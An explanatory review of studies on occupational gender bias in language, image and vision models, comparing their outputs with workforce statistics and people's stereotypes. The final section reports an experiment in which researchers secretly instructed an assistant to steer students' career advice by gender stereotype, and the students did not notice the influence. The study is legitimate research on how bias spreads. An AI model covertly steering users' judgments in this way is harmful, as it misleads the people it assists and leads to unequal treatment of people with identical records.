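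Bas tested five OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo). Each model read sentences such as "Accountant maintains financial records and prepares budgets" and had to answer "male" or "female". Bas treated the probabilities of the two answers as the model's shares of men and women, and calculated how far these diverged from American labour statistics and from Kennison and Trofe's stereotype ratings. All five models were closer to the labour statistics, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the closest to them.

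### Why the results disagree

Much of the conflict arises because Chen and colleagues based their conclusion about stereotypes on the order of the jobs, while Bas compared levels. The last two columns of the table also compare levels, and there the stories are closer to the workforce than to the stereotypes for every model, so the two studies agree on levels.

Neither result on levels is strong evidence that the models have learned the actual shares of women and men in occupations, though. Chen and colleagues' models wrote about a larger share of women than the workforce has, and the converted ratings imply a smaller share, so the models' outputs were bound to be further from the ratings than from the workforce. In Bas's test, the one-word answers probably had a similar effect. A model that has to choose between "male" and "female" often puts nearly all of the probability on one of them.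 Many real occupations are almost that one-sided, but average ratings seldom are, because an average at the end of the scale requires every respondent to choose the last point.

Suppose a model gives "female" a probability of 99% for a preschool teacher. If women are 97% of the workforce, the model's divergence from the workforce is about 0.009. If respondents' average rating is one point from the female end of the scale, which Chen and colleagues' formula converts to 83% women, the model's divergence from perceptions is about 0.146. The second divergence is 16 times as large, although preschool teachers are mostly women by all three measures.

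Something other than stereotypes could explain why the order of the jobs in the stories fits the ratings better than the workforce figures. Respondents rated the exact words used in the prompts, while the labour statistics describe official categories. "Writer" and "author", for example, have separate ratings but share one workforce figure. Poor matches of this kind seem to have weakened the link between perceptions and the workforce in the British data. They would also weaken the link between a model's output and the workforce, but not the link between its output and the ratings.

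The ratings date from 2003, which complicates the comparison in two ways. Bas points out that beliefs may have changed since then, so today's models could resemble today's perceptions more closely than the scores suggest. But the old ratings might also fit a model better than new ones, because language models learn from text written over many years, much of it when fewer women were doctors or lawyers. If a model's ranking of jobs resembles the 2003 workforce, it will agree with the 2003 ratings even if it doesn't reproduce people's mistakes about who does a job.

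Perceptions and workforce data also rank most jobs in a similar order. None of the three studies scores the models separately on jobs where the perceived majority sex differs from the actual one, such as waiting tables in Britain.

### Workers invented one at a time

Researchers have tested more models against workforce data alone. These audits show how a model's output differs from the actual workforce, but they can't show whether it matches people's stereotypes.

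*Generating the Modal Worker* had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium invent profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. Each profile included a name, age, gender, salary and short biography. DeepSeek wrote 1,000 profiles per occupation, and each of the other models wrote 10,000. In a typical occupation, GPT-4 gave 99% of the workers the same gender, Gemini 89%, and DeepSeek and Mistral 100%.

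The results form an S-shaped curve when plotted against the actual share of women. The models tend to write about too few women in occupations where women are a minority and too many where they are a majority. A model can exaggerate in this way even if its estimate of the share is accurate, because it generates each worker separately. If it correctly put the chance that a software developer is a man at 80% but chose the likelier gender every time, all of its software developers would be men.

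Choosing the likelier gender doesn't fully explain the results, because in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the invented workers were of the sex that is in the minority among real workers. In 20 of these cases, the model made a mostly male job mostly female. Women were 23% of American chefs in the labour statistics for 2023, but the four models made 59% to 100% of their chefs women. Gemini made 85% of software developers and 78% of engineers women, compared with 20% and 15% in the workforce.

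Kotek and colleagues had included chefs and doctors among their stereotypically male jobs, based on people's ratings. A model that makes most chefs women therefore matches neither the workforce nor the stereotype. Something else must have raised the share of women, perhaps the developers' attempt to make the output more diverse. The truck drivers, construction workers and electricians in the output were still overwhelmingly male.

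It is less clear from the study whether the models write about too many women overall. Women are overrepresented on average across occupations. But at the median occupation, where about 36% of real workers are women, the fitted curves are 7 to 11 points too high for three of the models and 8 points too low for Gemini. The curve for all four models together is 6 points too low, which is hard to reconcile with three of the four being too high. The curves give less weight to unusual occupations, which may explain why Gemini's is low even though it turned more male majorities into female ones than any other model. The evidence for exaggeration is firmer, since three of the four models gave nearly every worker in a typical occupation the same gender.

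Some tasks lead to less one-sided output. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025), several models wrote stories about people in 25 occupations, and the shares of women and men differed by only about 2%. With a method meant to reduce bias further, Claude wrote 12 stories about women and 12 about men for 21 of the 25 occupations. Those stories follow an even split, which depends on neither stereotypes nor the workforce.

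People in surveys underestimate how uneven the split between women and men is in occupations, giving shares too close to 50%. Models whose outputs exaggerate the split therefore can't simply be repeating people's estimates.

The models may still be reproducing how people picture an individual worker. Survey respondents state a percentage, while the models invent one person. People can know that a job includes some women and still picture a man, as the surgeon riddle showed. The fairest human comparison would be stories that people wrote from the same prompts, but none of these audits collected any.

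### Pictures with too few women

Image generators also fail to match the actual shares of women and men in occupations, but many of them show too many men. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) gave 75 prompts to 13 commercial systems in July 2025, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1, Google's Imagen 4 and xAI's Grok 2. A third of the prompts described jobs that men dominate, a third jobs that women dominate, and the rest jobs without a strong association with either gender.

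| Type of job | Men in the US workforce | Men in the images | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% | +11.9 |
| Neither | 49.8% | 68.3% | +18.5 |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% | +5.5 |

Contreras concluded that the systems amplify occupational stereotypes. They did so for the male jobs, but for the female jobs the images showed 22.5% men, more than the 17% in the workforce. The gap in the share of men between the male and female jobs was 70.5 percentage points in the images and 64.1 in the workforce, so the systems exaggerated the division of labour only slightly. Most of the error came from showing too many men in general, and this surplus was largest in jobs where the real workforce is evenly split.

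The workforce figures are a weak point, because Contreras obtained them by having four language models look up statistics. Errors of a few points could change the result for the female jobs, but could hardly change the one for the evenly split jobs. The share of images showing men also varied widely by system, from 73.3% for Recraft V3 and 66.7% for GPT Image 1 to 52.0% for Imagen 4 and 46.7% for Runway's Gen-4. Men's average share of the workforce across all the jobs was about 49%.

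Older open systems are much further from the actual workforce. *Newer Is Not Fairer*, published in September 2026, tested four versions of Stable Diffusion with 100 images per version for each of 20 occupations. Women are 82% of American social workers but appeared in 22% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures of them. They are 92% of hair stylists but appeared in 31% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures. In the ten occupations the researchers classed as historically female, 57.6% of all the pictures showed men.

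The pictures mostly show men as hairdressers and teachers of young children, although people think of both jobs as women's work and most of the workers are women. A generator that copied stereotypes would not make these mistakes. More likely, these versions draw a man unless the job is very strongly associated with women.

Newer versions of Stable Diffusion were not consistently more accurate. Men made up 65.5% of the people shown in the historically female occupations by Stable Diffusion XL, and 45.2% by the later Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But the later version showed 98% of pilots as men, compared with 80% to 88% in earlier versions. The actual American figure is 91%, so the earlier versions showed too many female pilots and the later one too few.

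A small test of GPT Image 1 in the same study found 68.5% men in five occupations, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion versions. The researchers picked those five because the Stable Diffusion versions were most skewed on them, so almost any other system would have looked less skewed.

The wording of a prompt also affects the gender of the people pictured. Kamali and colleagues used Midjourney to draw two pictures for each of 67 occupations, one from a prompt that named the job, such as "portrait of a doctor", and one from a prompt that described it, such as "someone who helps people in hospital". Men appeared in 82.1% of the pictures when the prompt named the job and 65.7% when it described it. The gender of the person pictured differed between the two prompts for 15 occupations. For 13 of these, including firefighter, astronaut and architect, naming the job produced a man and describing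 it produced a woman.

Kamali and colleagues attribute the difference to phrasing, but a description can also fit other jobs. Someone who helps people in hospital could be a nurse, so a picture of a woman might be a reasonable response to the prompt. Because each prompt produced only one picture, individual changes could also be due to chance, though 13 changes in one direction and two in the other probably are not.

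Models that interpret pictures may have a similar tendency. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), models had to guess the gender of workers whose faces were hidden or missing. One model noted that people associate florists with women but still guessed that the florist was a man.

### Direct questions and scripts in four countries

The same model can also give different results depending on whether it answers a question about a job or writes about someone who does it. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, showed this with eight models, including GPT-5.1, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small and three models adapted to Indian, Kenyan or Nigerian languages. GPT-5.1 is the newest commercial language model in the studies discussed here, but OpenAI has released newer ones since,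 so these findings may not hold for the systems most people now use.

Kazemi and colleagues first asked 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who most often does each of 12 jobs and 10 household tasks. The answers ranged from "almost always" men to "almost always" women, and they differed between countries. Americans saw secretaries as mostly women, while Indians saw them as mostly men. Americans also saw hairdressing as female, while Indians saw it as nearly neutral.

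The models then answered the same question for each country. For the five general models, which were not adapted to a particular country, the correlation between their answers and local perceptions averaged 0.81. When the models instead wrote a script or other piece of media about someone doing the job, the correlation fell by about 0.23 on average across all eight models, and the main characters were more often men than the direct answers implied. For the five general models, the direct answers correspond to an average of 44% men and the generated media to 66%. For cooks, the figures are 16% and 79%.

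These percentages are approximate because they depend on counting "most often men" as 75% men, much as Chen and colleagues had to convert ratings. The direction of the change doesn't depend on this conversion, since it stayed the same when Kazemi and colleagues reduced the direct answers to the three categories used for the characters (men, women and neither).

The shift was small and not statistically significant when the prompts about India, Kenya and Nigeria were in English. It was four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili, but there was no such effect in Hausa. An English-only audit would therefore have missed most of the shift in India.

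India is also the most interesting case for testing whether models follow perceptions or the workforce. In the American sample, which had only 30 people, perceptions of the 12 jobs had a correlation of 0.95 with labour statistics, so a model that agreed with one would also agree with the other. In India the correlation was only 0.42, though it was 0.89 for the five jobs in the formal economy. For the other jobs, Kazemi and colleagues think the statistics are more likely to be wrong than the respondents, because official surveys often miss women who work informally. They compared the models only with the perceptions, so the study doesn't show whether the models' answers for India were closer to perceptions or to the workforce.

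The surplus of men in the scripts seems to contradict the surplus of women in Chen and colleagues' stories. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the results depend on the roles, countries and languages in the prompts, and on whether researchers identify gender by pronouns or names. The type of text may also matter. Kazemi and colleagues asked for films, podcasts and videos, and studies of film and television have found about three men for every woman. A model that has learned from film scripts may reproduce this imbalance in its own scripts but follow different patterns in short stories.

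When Kazemi and colleagues asked for "diverse and balanced representation across genders", the correlation between the gender of GPT-5.1's characters and local perceptions fell from 0.45 to −0.22. The characters now tended, if anything, to be women in the roles that people associate with men. Asking the models to match the country's actual demographics brought no reliable improvement, even though they had described local patterns fairly well when asked directly.

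### What training contributes

Chen and colleagues suspected that the surplus of women in stories comes from fine-tuning, the later stages of training that turn a program for predicting text into a helpful assistant. Developers might have overcorrected for the scarcity of women in older text. Their evidence was that men were the main characters in 82% of stories by GPT-2 XL, a model from before such training was common. But GPT-2 XL is also much older and smaller than GPT-4o and learned from different text, so any of these differences could explain the result.

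*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (October 2026) provides a better test by following one model, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, through its training. The Allen Institute for AI has published the model's training data and a copy of the model from each stage. The base model has only learned to predict text. It then learns from example conversations, from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from tasks whose answers a computer can check. The researchers had each version write short life stories of people in 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't specify gender.

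In a preliminary test, the base model overrepresented women relative to the 2025 American figures in nearly all of the 84 occupations, so this model's surplus of women began before any fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning made characters more likely to be women. Compared with the base model, the odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the example conversations, 2.77 times after the paired answers and 3.14 times after the final stage. These figures multiply odds, not percentages, so the last would raise the share of women among characters in a job from 60% to 82%, or from 10% to 26%.

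The paper describes a steady rise through the three stages. The increase over the base model is well supported, but the margins of error for the three stages overlap heavily, so the smaller increases between later stages could be due to chance.

The largest jump, from the base model to the first fine-tuned version, may come partly from a change in the prompt. The base model can't follow instructions, so it had to continue a text that began in the first person, whereas the later versions all received the same prompts, which asked directly for a story.

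The text used for fine-tuning doesn't explain the increase either. In the example conversations, words such as "she" and "mother" were 7.7% more common than their male counterparts, too small a difference to double the odds. Most passages that mentioned the selected occupations were about men. If the model had copied those passages, the share of women should have fallen.

Male-dominated occupations remained the least likely to have female characters. After allowing for the training stage and other factors, the odds that a character was a woman were 0.006 times as high for a carpenter as for an artist, and 8.2 times as high for a secretary as for an artist. This resembles the pattern in Chen and colleagues' stories, where women were too common overall but the order of jobs by share of women was familiar.

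Research on an earlier model from the same institute suggests the opposite. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied the first OLMo 7B and Dolma, the text it was trained on, in *How Far Can Bias Go?* They took up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted male and female words in the sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. Women's share was lower in the text than in the American workforce, and slightly lower still in the base model's output. Fine-tuning raised their share but left the stereotypical pattern in place.

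The results for the first OLMo fit Chen and colleagues' conjecture quite well, but fine-tuning can explain only part of the results for OLMo 3. It is unclear why the two base models differ, since both their training text and their prompts were different. Thaler and colleagues used openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", while the prompt for OLMo 3 introduced a personal narrative and included gender among the details to be filled in. Newer training data may also contain stories full of women by earlier chatbots, but neither study tested this. Outside researchers cannot run the same comparison on GPT-4o or Gemini because their base models and training data are not public.

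### From an assistant to students' essays

A model's associations matter more if people adopt them. *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 123 students at an English-medium university. Each student read a short biography of a recent graduate and wrote a career plan for that person. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students worked without AI, some with a neutral version of Llama 3.3 70B, and some with a version secretly instructed to suggest stereotypically male jobs for men and stereotypically female jobs for women.

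| Help with the essay | Students | Job matched the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Biased assistant | 42 | 71.4% |
| No AI | 40 | 45.0% |
| Neutral assistant | 41 | 39.0% |

The biased assistant clearly changed which jobs the students recommended. Students who used it had a rate of 71.4%, close to the 74.0% the biased model reached when it wrote essays by itself. The difference between the neutral assistant and no AI could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that a neutral assistant makes people's recommendations less stereotyped.

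Hossain and colleagues called a job stereotypically female if more than 60% of the Americans who do it are women, and defined stereotypically male jobs in the same way. Recommending nursing to a woman therefore counted as a match because most nurses are women, whatever the students believed about nursing. By this definition, the biased assistant brought the essays closer to the real division of labour. The harm is that students gave different advice to people with identical records.

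The biased assistant mostly affected how students judged the women in the biographies. Students recommended a mostly female job to 15% of the women when using the neutral assistant and to 70% when using the biased one. The share of men for whom they recommended a mostly male job rose only from 62% to 74%. Students with the biased assistant also described the women in less agentic terms, with fewer sentences about achievement and independence, while their descriptions of the men hardly changed.

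The experiment shows that bias can pass from an assistant to a writer, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Hossain and colleagues used instructions to make the assistant biased, and the students had to send it at least three messages. Without those instructions, the same model recommended jobs held mostly by men 67.5% of the time, to women and men alike. An ordinary assistant might therefore steer all students' essays towards jobs that men dominate.

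The students did not notice the assistant's influence, so they had little chance of correcting for it. Those with the biased assistant rated its effect on their recommendations slightly lower than those with the neutral one did, and none of the 42 reported anything unusual about its suggestions.
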